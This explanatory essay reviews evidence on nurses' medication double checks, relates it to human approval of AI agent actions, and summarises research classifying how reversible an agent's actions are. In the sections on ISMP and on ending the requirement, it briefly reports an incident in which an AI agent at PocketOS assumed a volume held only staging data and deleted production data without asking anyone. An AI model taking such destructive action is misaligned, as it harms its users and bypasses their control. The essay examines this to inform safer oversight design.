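Insulin is a standard high-alert drug, and hospitals give it often enough to test double checks on real patients. Cleveland Clinic's *CNS Studies Insulin Double-Checking Procedure* (2016) describes a trial that Mary Beth Modic, a nurse specialist in diabetes, led on five wards of an American hospital. Over four weeks, nurses caring for 266 patients had more than 5,200 occasions to give insulin under the skin. The researchers randomly assigned some nurses to their usual routine, which had no double check, and others to a seven-step procedure. Nurses following the procedure asked a colleague for an independent check, and the steps included reviewing the order and blood sugar result, verifying the insulin and the amount in the syringe, and confirming that the dose was necessary.

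With the double check, 71.2% of occasions were free of errors, against 66.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between nurses and patients, the researchers found that the check reduced only missed doses of insulin. It made no measurable difference to wrong doses, wrong preparations or wrong times.

The trial could hardly have shown a benefit from double checking, because about 97% of the errors concerned timing, which a second nurse's check can't correct. If roughly a third of occasions involved an error and only 3% of those errors were about something else, the whole trial had only about 50 non-timing errors, split between the two groups. With so few, even a check that caught half of the wrong doses might not have produced a noticeable difference between the groups.

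The researchers also counted errors from patient charts and from cards on which nurses recorded what the double check had caught. If a nurse working alone drew up six units instead of five but wrote down five, the chart presumably wouldn't show the error. Wrong amounts in the syringe were therefore more likely to be counted in the group with a second nurse, which would make double checks look less effective than they were. An operator testing checks on an agent could have the same problem if it counted only the errors that the checkers report.

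### Nine wards in Sydney

A team led by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University in Australia carried out the largest direct observation of double checks. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises the study for a general audience. Between April and September 2016, observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded each drug, dose and route without seeing the patient's medication chart. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared these records with the charts.

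Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs, described each step in detail and included a flow chart. Of the 3,563 doses the policy covered, 36 (1.0%) got an independent check. For another 3,296 (92.5%), nurses did a primed check, in which one told the other what to expect on at least one step. The remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none.

The team compared the doses using an odds ratio, the odds of an error with a double check divided by the odds without one. A ratio below 1 means fewer errors with the check. For doses under the rule, the ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.21. The raw error rates were almost identical, at 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Errors in double-checked doses were not noticeably less serious either.

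This is fairly good evidence that primed checks did little on those wards. It is weaker evidence that they did nothing, because the unchecked group had only 231 doses and the interval includes a 35% reduction in the odds of an error. The unchecked doses also weren't a random sample. Nurses may have skipped the check when a dose was simple or when a colleague was hard to find, and these reasons would bias the comparison in opposite directions. With only 36 independent checks, the researchers could not judge independent checking, as they acknowledged.

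The policy did not require double checks for the remaining 1,577 doses, such as skin creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of them, and these had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 for single-checked doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from wrong doses, which occurred 17.3 times per 100 double-checked doses and 29.0 times per 100 single-checked ones. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so independence does not explain the lower error rate.

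Westbrook's team suggests that nurses asked for help when they were unsure, and that a check made for a specific reason works better than one made only because a rule requires it. Nurses with less than two years' experience were indeed more likely to ask. If this explanation is right, an agent that stops for a check when it is uncertain might get better checks than one that has to stop every time.

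But selection could also explain the result, even if the checks had no effect. Nurses double-checked more often when they weren't multitasking, after 6 p.m., and when the drug wasn't given by mouth. The researchers adjusted for 13 factors, including these, but couldn't adjust for how careful a nurse was. Careful nurses may ask for more second checks and would have made fewer errors anyway. If nurses instead asked for checks mainly on doses they found difficult, the study would understate the benefit, because those doses would have had more errors without the check.

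The difference between required and voluntary checks may not be real. The odds ratios of 0.89 and 0.71 have widely overlapping intervals, and the gap between them is about as large as chance would usually produce. Only one result is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that voluntary checks work better.

The website Patient Safety Solutions objects that the Sydney hospital required double checks for an unusually high share of its doses, which probably made them perfunctory. If so, the result may not apply to a hospital that double-checks only a few high-alert drugs. The objection is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with a comparably careful ward study.

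*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, shows how misleading such comparisons can be when they are unadjusted. Its results seem to favour checking everything, because units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. However, units with no double checks had only 1.65 times the odds of those that checked every drug, a difference that chance could explain. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be far worse than checking none. More likely, units that had a problem with errors introduced checks for their riskiest drugs, or units with such checks were better at noticing and reporting errors.

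### The 2026 trial of independent checks

Since nurses almost never do independent checks on the wards, Westbrook's team tested these checks in a simulation study published in March 2026. The team recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. In all, the nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect a planted error.

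Nurses caught 77.7% of the errors with independent double checks and 66.3% with single checks. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the detection rate was 11% higher in relative terms with double checks (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%). This is the best evidence so far that an independent second check catches errors that one nurse misses, but the gain is modest for a second nurse's work.

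The gain came entirely from nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks. Nurses with less experience caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in effect between the two groups is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers could randomise only the type of check, not the nurses' experience.

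The less experienced nurses were better at checking alone, and Westbrook writes that the difference was significant. Perhaps they followed each step more deliberately, while their senior colleagues relied on habit until the procedure made them slow down, but the detection rates alone can't confirm that. The rates suggest that an operator shouldn't assume its most senior developer is the best person to approve an agent's actions alone.

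The team also looked for social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task. They compared nurses' performance when checking alone with their performance as the first of two checkers. The job is the same, except that in a pair a colleague checks afterwards. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. If this is a simple ratio, they caught about 58% of the errors as first checkers and 73% alone.

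Westbrook writes that nurses overall were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. This can only refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did. This distinction is easy to miss. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*, which announces funding for Westbrook's programme to replace double checks, states that the procedure does not improve error detection. However, the team's own trial found a large improvement when experienced nurses checked independently.

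Besides reduced effort, deference to the second checker could explain the drop. A nurse with a vague doubt about a dose might raise it when working alone but leave it to the second checker when there is one. This would look the same as loafing in the data, and it would be just as bad for the patient if the second checker then noticed nothing.

### Why the second nurse added so little

If two nurses each independently miss 33.7% of errors, both will miss 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337), and the pair should catch 88.6%. In the trial, pairs caught only 77.7%, so they missed about twice as many errors as they would have if their misses were independent.

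Putting these numbers into the formula for correlated misses from the previous section gives:

r = (0.223 − 0.337²) / (0.337 × 0.663) ≈ 0.49

The misses therefore had an estimated correlation of about 0.5, the level that nuclear safety analysts call high dependence. This estimate is rough. It ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the confidence interval for the double-check result, and it is about 0.67 when calculated from the adjusted gain of 11% instead of the plain detection rates.

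The same multiplication can be done for the other simulations that compared one check with two.

| Simulation | Caught with one check | Caught with two | Expected with two if misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |
| Sepsis, wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| British children's hospital | 64% | 88% | 87% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| 2026 trial, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
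| 2026 trial, five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The British pairs did about as well as two independent checkers would. But they had only 42 problems to find, so their true detection rate could be as low as 75%, which would also fit a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkers. In the sepsis simulation, the pairs did better than independent checkers would. Two nurses who each catch 9% of wrong doses can't catch more than 18% between them if they work as they do alone, yet these pairs caught 33%. Either the pairs were lucky, or the double check made the nurses talk or pay closer attention.

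Early-career nurses in the 2026 trial caught 73.0% of errors alone but only 67.0% in pairs. The result for pairs is below the possible range, and no correlation can explain it, because even two nurses who always miss the same errors would catch as many as one. If the drop isn't due to chance, these nurses must have checked less well in pairs than alone. For the experienced nurses, the implied correlation is only about 0.17.

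Loafing can't fully explain the overall shortfall. Suppose each nurse in a pair catches 10% fewer errors than they would alone, or about 60% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would still catch 84%. Loafing would then account for a little under half of the gap between 88.6% and 77.7%. Explaining the rest would take a correlation of about 0.25 between the two nurses' misses.

Differences in how hard the errors were to catch could explain the entire gap without any loafing. Suppose that a third of the planted errors were hard and each nurse missed 80% of them, while the rest were easy and each nurse missed 10%. One nurse would then catch 66.7% of all errors. Two nurses checking independently, each trying as hard as a nurse working alone, would catch 78%. These figures are almost identical to the trial's. The assumed spread in difficulty is also quite plausible, since White's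 nurses caught most pump programming errors and no clinical decision errors.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If loafing is the main problem, a hospital might get more from a second nurse by making each nurse answerable for a separate part of the check. If some errors are hard to see, it would do better to replace the second nurse with a barcode scanner or a computer calculation, which may easily catch errors that nurses miss. The comparison of first checkers with single checkers suggests that at least some loafing occurred, especially among newer nurses. To measure the effect of difficulty, researchers would have to compare how often nurses missed each planted error.

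An operator doesn't need to settle this if it tests the two checkers together with planted errors. Multiplying these nurses' separate miss rates would have predicted only about half of the errors they let through.

### Double checks in an emergency

In all of these simulations, nurses had some reason to expect that they could check carefully. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019) studied double checks under much greater pressure. Fifteen teams, each with two doctors and two nurses, treated a mannequin representing a baby with either prolonged seizures or suspected meningococcal sepsis. The researchers filmed them from several angles, including with cameras on the nurses' heads, and reviewed the recordings step by step.

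The teams gave 180 doses, and 52 of these (29%) involved an error. The researchers' panel rated 16 of the errors as moderate and six as severe. Staff noticed only two of the 52 after giving the drug.

In 29 cases, the mistake happened before the nurses' double check, so they could still have stopped it, but all 29 mistakes reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the mistake but failed to recognise it. In the other 15, they evidently didn't check that step. The nurses most often left out the route and method, such as whether to inject a drug at once or infuse it slowly.

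These double checks may have caught other errors that the study didn't count, because Appelbaum and colleagues use the term "medication error" only for mistakes that reached the patient. The study also had no teams working without double checks. Still, the 15 cases show that even an attentive, independent check can miss an error in something it doesn't cover. A nurse who recalculates the dose correctly won't notice that the pump is set to deliver it in five minutes instead of 20. Likewise, a second checker who confirms the amount of an agent's payment will miss a wrong account number unless the check includes it.

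The most serious error shows how a source can mislead everyone who reads it. The doctors ordered two 32 mg doses of thiopentone, an anaesthetic. A nurse instead read the line above on the chart, which listed 160 mg of a seizure drug, and the team gave two 160 mg doses.

### The missing evidence on harm

Hospitals double-check drugs to prevent harm to patients, but researchers have mostly measured errors. None of the 13 studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed looked at whether double checks reduced harm. In the Sydney ward study, a reviewer rated how much harm each error could have caused. These ratings are closer to what hospitals need to know than error counts are, but they don't measure actual injuries.

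*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) came nearer to measuring patient outcomes. The researchers' American unit stopped requiring independent double checks for high-risk drugs, and they reviewed 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months. According to Westbrook, errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. That is reassuring, but deaths and length of stay are crude measures of harm. Most children who die in intensive care die of their illness, so a few extra deaths or injuries from drug errors would be almost impossible to detect in the totals.

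The error count in that study depended on staff reports. A second nurse might notice and report an error, so removing that nurse could lower the number of reports even if errors rose.

Part of the difficulty is the number of doses a proper trial would need. Suppose that one dose in 1,000 of a high-alert drug seriously injures a patient, and that a double check halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 doses with the check and another 47,000 without it. If the drug seriously injured a patient in only one dose in 10,000, they would need about ten times as many. The 2026 trial had 1,160 simulated doses.

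Koyama's team doubts that double checks prevent much harm, because only a small share of medication errors injure anyone. ISMP replies that errors are far more likely to cause injury with the drugs it would reserve the checks for. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the checks any better at catching those errors. To learn whether the checks prevent harm, researchers would have to test them specifically on high-alert drugs and record whether nurses did them independently.

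Researchers have also paid much less attention to false stops than to missed errors. A false stop occurs when a checker blocks or delays a correct dose. A nurse who questioned every order would do very well in a simulation that scored only detected errors, but on a ward would keep patients waiting for painkillers and antibiotics they needed.

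## Why required double checks weaken and whether to keep them

A hospital can require a double check on every dose of a drug and still rarely get a thorough one. The geriatric department of Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland requires an independent double check for all opioids. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) describes a training exercise there in which 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared morphine for a mannequin in a room with planted errors. Once the dose was ready, two assessors scored the pair's double check on seven items: the patient, drug, dose, route and time, whether they worked from the original prescription and drug container, and whether they spoke aloud. The median pair completed one of the seven.

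The pairs checked the dose most often (48%), while only 24% checked the patient's identity again and 9% the route. Yet 95% had already drawn up the right volume, and 40% never noticed that the name and birth date on the wristband differed from those in the record. Checking the volume could even mislead them. The prescription was for 3 mg of morphine, or 0.3 mL of a solution containing 10 mg per mL, but the only oral solution in the cabinet contained 1 mg per mL. A pair that drew up the prescribed 0.3 mL from it would have only a tenth of the prescribed dose.

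The exercise probably makes the staff look more careless than they are. Each pair prepared the dose together, so they may have seen no reason to repeat what they had just done. For instance, 99% avoided the planted timing hazard by looking up when the patient had last received morphine, but only 12% checked the time again. Even so, a check that mostly covers the volume gives little protection against the wrong patient or the wrong bottle.

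### How a required check loses force

Habit is one reason double checks weaken. ISMP describes checkers who perform the steps without really appraising the work, and others who stop looking once the first few details seem right. Familiarity encourages such habits. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, which covers 14 studies, reports that Dutch nurses said they were less likely to ask for a second check on a drug they gave often, and that Australian nurses skipped the identity check for children they knew. Most doses are correct, so a nurse who skips a check usually sees nothing go wrong and has little reason to stop.

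Seniority and trust also weaken checks. Junior nurses in New Zealand hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. In Australia, nurses were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in a colleague, so a trusted nurse's errors get less scrutiny. When senior nurses there skipped checks, newly graduated nurses also became less likely to do them.

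When two people are responsible for a dose, each may also rely on the other. The drop in first checkers' performance in the 2026 simulation trial fits this explanation. ISMP notes that many staff value double checks mainly as a way to share responsibility. The comfort of sharing it may be part of why they look less closely.

Other causes are mostly practical. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier to double-checking, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said the lack of a second nurse reduced adherence. Australian graduate nurses double-checked 97% of designated drugs in the medication room, where colleagues were already gathered, but only 80% at the bedside, where they had to bring someone along.

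Nurses also tend to drop the steps that take the most work. Observers at the British hospital found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but both nurses calculated the dose independently in only 30% of cases. Calculation is the step that two nurses can do fully independently, so they usually skipped the most useful part of the procedure.

More training does not necessarily help. In a Malaysian newborn intensive care unit, covert observers found that nurses had a colleague check the calculation for 79.3% of 188 doses. The unit then gave staff feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure. A year after the first observation, nurses had the calculation checked for 4.7% of 169 doses, although several other steps had improved. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the lack of a second nurse and to reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. A fall that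 steep probably had causes besides the training, such as a change in staffing, but the training did not offset them.

An American children's hospital did much better with a narrower check, in which two people verify the programming of infusion pumps in radiology. Over 24 rounds of small tests, its anaesthesia team revised the reminders and records and built the check into the timeout, a pause in which staff confirm details before a procedure. The share of pumps that two people verified rose from zero to 90%, and the checks caught four programming errors before they reached a patient. More than 90% of cases started without delay. The project had no comparison group, but its results suggest that people will do a check that is specific and comes when they have already stopped work.

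Some reported successes are less convincing because they measure paperwork. Two American rehabilitation units introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign, and documented insulin checks rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks. A Chinese hospital reported, based on inspections and nursing records, that staff carried out 100% of required checks. You can't tell from either figure what the second person looked at. An AI agent's approval log has the same weakness, because a gate can make a developer click "approve" before a deletion without ensuring that they looked up the volume. People who supervise agents also tire of approvals, much as nurses tire of checks.

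### What the checks cost

In the Sydney ward study, a double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and its policy required a double check for 69% of them, which adds up to 133 nurse-hours a day, or almost 17 eight-hour shifts. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, put the annual cost for that 340-bed hospital at about £1.3 million.

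These figures leave out the time the first nurse spends looking for a colleague. They also come mostly from primed checks, because the Sydney nurses hardly ever did independent ones. In the 2026 simulation trial, reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, independent checks took about five minutes longer than single checks for each set of medicines (confidence interval two to eight minutes). The trial registry ISRCTN (2026) gives an estimate of £412 million to £1.28 billion a year for the whole of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The top of that range is three times the bottom, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

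A hospital couldn't turn all of this time into savings, because scattered six-minute breaks don't add up to a shift it can cut, but nurses could spend those minutes with patients. The second nurse also has to interrupt other work to do the check, which can cause mistakes in that work. Double checks also make patients wait. Westbrook points to late pain relief and late antibiotics as possible harms, and a late antibiotic can be dangerous to a patient with sepsis.

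### ISMP's case for a few well-chosen checks

ISMP accepts much of this criticism. It does not recommend independent double checks for all high-alert drugs, or for all vulnerable patients such as children. It argues that a few checks at the most dangerous points will work better than many, because lack of time is a recurring reason checks fail. It also warns hospitals against keeping a check just because they have always done it.

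ISMP advises hospitals to choose double checks by starting where an error could do the most harm, for example with intravenous opioids, insulin, heparin or chemotherapy. The hospital should then decide which error the check is meant to catch, exactly what the checker must verify to catch it, and whether a double check is the best way to do so. Finally, it should look at the safeguards it already has against the same risk.

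ISMP's example shows why the last question matters. A cancer unit is deciding whether a nurse should continue to recalculate each patient's body surface area, which determines the dose of many chemotherapy drugs. The prescriber already calculates it, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it independently. But nobody verifies that the drug is due on this day of this treatment cycle. Having the nurse verify the treatment day instead would add no work and would cover an error that could otherwise reach the patient.

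Other methods are often better than a check by a second person. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the drug, dose and patient at the bedside. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the order. ISMP also favours physical barriers, standard procedures and hard stops, which are computer alerts that block a step until someone corrects the problem. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that ISMP ranks checklists and double checks fourth among seven kinds of error-reduction strategy.

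Scanning can replace much of a manual check. At two Dutch hospitals, nurses said their barcode and electronic record systems completed five of the seven checking steps. In the Lausanne exercise, a scanner would have caught the mismatched wristband that 40% of pairs missed, and Hannou and colleagues note that such systems can also flag expired drugs and recorded allergies. Scanning also avoids the boredom and deference to senior colleagues that can weaken human checks. But it doesn't show whether the doctor ordered the right drug or the nurse set the pump to the right speed. For pump programming and mixed-up infusion lines, ISMP thinks a second person at the bedside may be the best safeguard.

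Technology can also make a manual check harder. Sydney nurses were less likely to do a required double check with electronic charts than with paper ones. Two nurses had to log in to record the check, which took longer than signing a chart. An operator that makes developers open three screens to approve an agent's payment should expect them to look for ways around the check.

Judged by ISMP's questions, the PocketOS deletion also called for an automated check rather than a second person. The most harmful error was deleting production data. A program could have looked up the volume's environment and refused the call, which would have been faster and more reliable than asking a tired developer.

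### The case for ending the requirement

Westbrook would go further and end mandatory double-checking. In the May 2026 article, Westbrook calls it a low-value practice that spread from American hospitals in the 1960s. Hospitals borrowed the idea from engineers, who add spare parts to a machine so that it keeps working if one fails, but they didn't test whether a second nurse provides the same protection. More than 40% of Australian nurses now have a postgraduate qualification, and hospitals have since gained barcode scanners, electronic charts and better packaging. Westbrook would therefore let nurses decide when a dose needs a second check.

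A project to try this is under way in Australia, where two nurses must verify 70% to 90% of the medicines given to children in hospital. According to Macquarie University, Westbrook has A$5 million from the Medical Research Future Fund to design and introduce a national programme that changes how hospitals give medicines to children.

The strongest evidence for Westbrook's position comes from the Sydney study, which found no clear benefit from required checks as nurses actually did them. Almost all of those checks were primed. ISMP could reply that nurses should do the checks properly, but Westbrook reports that the nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly considered independent checks unfeasible on a busy ward. If they are right, a hospital that requires independent checks everywhere will mostly get primed ones.

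Both sides would abolish most of today's checks, but they disagree about who should choose the remaining ones. ISMP wants the hospital to choose them in advance, while Westbrook wants the nurse to choose at the bedside.

Westbrook's own trial points to a weakness in letting nurses decide at the bedside when to get a second check. Independent checks helped only nurses with at least five years' experience, but in both the Sydney study and the Dutch interviews, less experienced nurses tended to be the ones who asked for a check when they had a choice. If hospitals left the decision to nurses, most checks might go to people who gained nothing measurable from them in the trial. Experienced nurses might not ask when they needed to, because nurses don't request checks for errors they don't suspect. This isn't decisive, since a check requested because of a specific doubt may well work better than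 one in a simulation.

That is a serious problem for agents too. The agent at PocketOS guessed that the volume belonged only to staging and deleted it without asking anyone. Letting agents decide when to request a check would not have prevented the deletion.

One weakness of ISMP's approach is that short lists tend to grow. Westbrook writes that many hospitals have expanded the number of drugs that require a double check. Nobody has proven that nurses would do the remaining checks more carefully if there were fewer, though the American pump project is encouraging. On the present evidence, it is probably better to keep a required check for a handful of errors that could kill and that no scanner can catch, and to write down exactly what the second person must verify. The case for having two nurses check most other drugs is weak.

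### Where hospitals dropped or narrowed their checks

Hospitals that have stopped requiring double checks should be the best test of this, but their results are hard to interpret. In a 2018 nursing project on insulin injections, nurses first used independent double checks and then single checks. Over seven weeks, they gave or omitted insulin on 1,528 occasions for 92 patients. The share of occasions with an error did not differ significantly between the two phases. Wrong timing was the most common error, and it was more common with double checks, which lengthened the average time between the blood sugar test and the injection by 11.7 minutes. Blood sugar can change during that delay, especially if the patient starts a meal.

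The project is better evidence about delay than about safety. The phases came one after the other, so any other change on the wards could have affected the comparison. The project was also too small to detect a rise in the most dangerous errors. If the phases were about equal in size and wrong doses doubled from 1% to 2%, there would have been about eight in the first phase and 15 in the second, and chance could easily produce that gap.

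An outpatient cancer centre in Singapore made its double checks optional after an attempt to make them more independent failed and people worried that the checks had become a ritual. Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and about four a year afterwards. These counts, like those in the American intensive care study by Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, depend on staff reports, which may fall just because there are fewer second checkers to report errors.

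In the Italian survey of newborn units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors (at least five a year). This result can't be used as evidence against ISMP's selective approach, because the survey measured how many errors units reported, which may have little to do with how many they made.

More than half of the 89 Italian units reported fewer than five medication errors in 2020. The newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki filed about 300 reports a year, so the Italian units probably made more errors than they reported. Most of them had no annual error report and were estimating from memory two or three years later. The units that reported more errors also tended to have better ways of finding them, which probably explains their higher counts. Units with an electronic reporting system had 4.75 times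 the odds of being in the high-error group, and units that allowed anonymous reports had 3.11 times the odds.

Location had an even larger effect. Units in northern Italy had 14.5 times the odds of reporting errors compared with units in the south and islands. If northern units were also more likely to follow international advice and limit their checks to high-alert drugs, that alone could link selective checks to reported errors. The researchers analysed each factor separately, so their results can't rule this out. They wrote at one point that selective checks detected errors more effectively and at another that the results favoured more thorough checking.

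### English hospitals and a study of single checks

England has no national rule requiring double checks for most drugs, so its hospitals have written their own. Halligan and colleagues sent Freedom of Information requests to 118 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, and analysed 82 policies. All 82 required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids. Of these policies, 78% required them for all medicines given to children, 77% for intravenous drugs and 59% for chemotherapy or other cell-killing drugs. The policies also required them for "complex" calculations in 78% of cases, though few defined the word. Some policies let patients act as the second checker for their own insulin.

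About 63% of the policies said the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why it mattered. Halligan's team also surveyed medication safety officers, who oversee error reporting and learning in each trust. Of the 48 who responded, 4% thought staff always followed the policy, 29% most of the time and 33% some of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because the officers don't do the checks themselves and fewer than half of those invited replied. One officer suspected nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

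The team suspects that policies grow in response to local mistakes. After an error with intravenous fluid, a trust might add fluids to its list. An earlier English study, *Double checking medicines* (2008), reviewed 991 drug error reports from one hospital. Errors had got past double checks, but the follow-up did not appear to examine how staff had done those checks. A hospital that keeps adding checks without examining how staff do the existing ones will not learn why those failed. Agent operators could easily make the same mistake by adding an approval step after every incident.

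Removing a check can also remove benefits unrelated to catching errors. A second person makes it harder for someone to steal controlled drugs, and nurses find it reassuring to share the burden. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) expect some groups to be more anxious about losing that reassurance, including newly qualified nurses, nurses trained abroad and nurses from ethnic minorities, who face more disciplinary action after incidents.

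A British study, SAM-I, is now preparing for a proper trial. In *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to make single checks the default in six hospital services across three trusts. The electronic chart will no longer require a second signature for the affected drugs. Nurses will get training, posters and access to dosing references, and managers must commit to a no-blame response if something goes wrong. New and temporary staff can use a "supported single check", in which they prepare the dose alone but discuss one difficult point, such as a calculation, with a colleague.

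ISRCTN registered the study on 7 August 2026 and listed it as not yet recruiting, with enrolment due to begin on 1 September. *SAM-I Feasibility Study*, a page from NIHR, the British public body funding the research, lists the study as under way and gives an end date of September 2027, while ISRCTN gives April 2028.

SAM-I is meant to find out whether wards can switch to single checks and whether observers can measure errors reliably. It won't show whether single checks are safe, nor is it meant to. It compares the same wards before and after the change, without random assignment or a control group, and the plan includes no statistical test of the difference. Before the change, observers will watch about 30 doses per ward that require a double check, and afterwards about 30 that no longer require one, for a total of roughly 180 in each period. If a third of doses had an error in both periods,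 the margin of error for the difference would be about ten percentage points either way.

If that works, the researchers plan a larger trial in which groups of wards switch at different times. They will first have to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in errors they would still accept as "no worse". This will be partly a value judgement about how many extra errors the saved nursing time is worth. SAM-I also excludes cancer wards, which have their own checking procedures, so it will provide little evidence about chemotherapy, one of the treatments for which ISMP most wants to keep a second check.

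## Whether an agent's action can be undone

Nurses check an injection before giving it because nobody can take it back. Many of an agent's mistakes are easier to repair. If a coding agent damages a file and the developer has a good copy, restoring it takes a minute, and a second check on every edit would probably take more time than fixing the mistakes. Operators therefore need to know which actions they can undo. An undo command is a poor guide because it may restore only part of what changed or destroy someone else's work.

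### Three requirements for exact restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a test that counts an action as reversible if it meets three requirements. First, a full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the party that acted must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. Third, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

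An action can fail any one of the conditions for being undone. Suppose an agent removes an employee's access to the payroll system. The system's log may list exactly which permissions the employee had. But if the agent's account can remove permissions and not grant them, the agent lacks the authority to restore the access, and an administrator has to do it. PocketOS also lacked the authority it needed, and got its database back only when Railway's staff restored it.

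The test doesn't account for the chance that the tool malfunctions or for how bad the result would be. Deleting a scratch file that has no copy is irreversible but harmless, while a shop that corrects a wrong price within the hour may already have lost a lot of money. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility as one of several questions, including severity and whether the agent had permission to act.

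### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a row in a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded prior state, with all three requirements met | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a bounded cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee |
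| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Revoking an employee's password |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Publishing a customer's medical record |

R2 covers compensable actions, which can't be undone exactly but can be made good at a bounded, known cost. R3 also includes every change to access, login details, service availability or the physical world, even if the change is easy to reverse.

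If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An agent that edits a private file and then publishes it has done something irreversible, even though the edit alone could be undone. An unclassified tool counts as R4. A tool whose effects vary widely with the request starts in the class of its most harmful use, and only narrowly defined harmless requests get a lower class. A database request that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, may not be harmless, because it can call a function that changes something.

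Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that screens agents' tool calls with a similar scheme. It has a separate category for actions that someone can reverse only while a condition holds, as with a ticket that is refundable until check-in. The program gives each step a score between 0 (irreversible) and 1 (fully reversible). A compensable step gets w × (1 − loss), where w is a person's confidence in the label and the loss is a weight for something like a cancellation fee. The score for a sequence is that of its least reversible step:

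score of the sequence = lowest score of any step

If an agent books a ticket (0.9), changes a seat (1) and publishes the passenger's itinerary (0), the sequence scores 0. The program blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

Taking the lowest score keeps a single irreversible step from being averaged away, but it overstates how recoverable long sequences are. If each of three undo steps had a 90% chance of working, and their failures were unrelated, all three would work only 73% of the time, yet the lowest score would still be 0.9. Kang and colleagues call the undo sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed.

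### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery on small examples they built for the purpose. In the first experiment, they saved a copy of a text file before an agent edited it, then tried three ways of undoing the edit. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

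| After the agent's edit | Put the whole copy back | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

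Each result was the same for all four variants of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole copy therefore erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had done some. An operator who tested this method on a file that nobody else was using would see it work and miss this problem.

This exposes a gap in a common definition of reversibility. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count an action as reversible if doing it and then its inverse leaves everything as it was. Their examples include creating a file and then deleting it. That works if nothing happens in between. If a colleague does something after the agent acts, a good undo should leave the result of the colleague's action alone:

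undo ∘ colleague's action ∘ agent's action = colleague's action

The action to the right of each ∘ happens first. The three-way merge satisfies the condition when the two edits are in separate paragraphs, but restoring the whole copy does not. Deleting a file that the agent created also fails if a colleague has since written in it.

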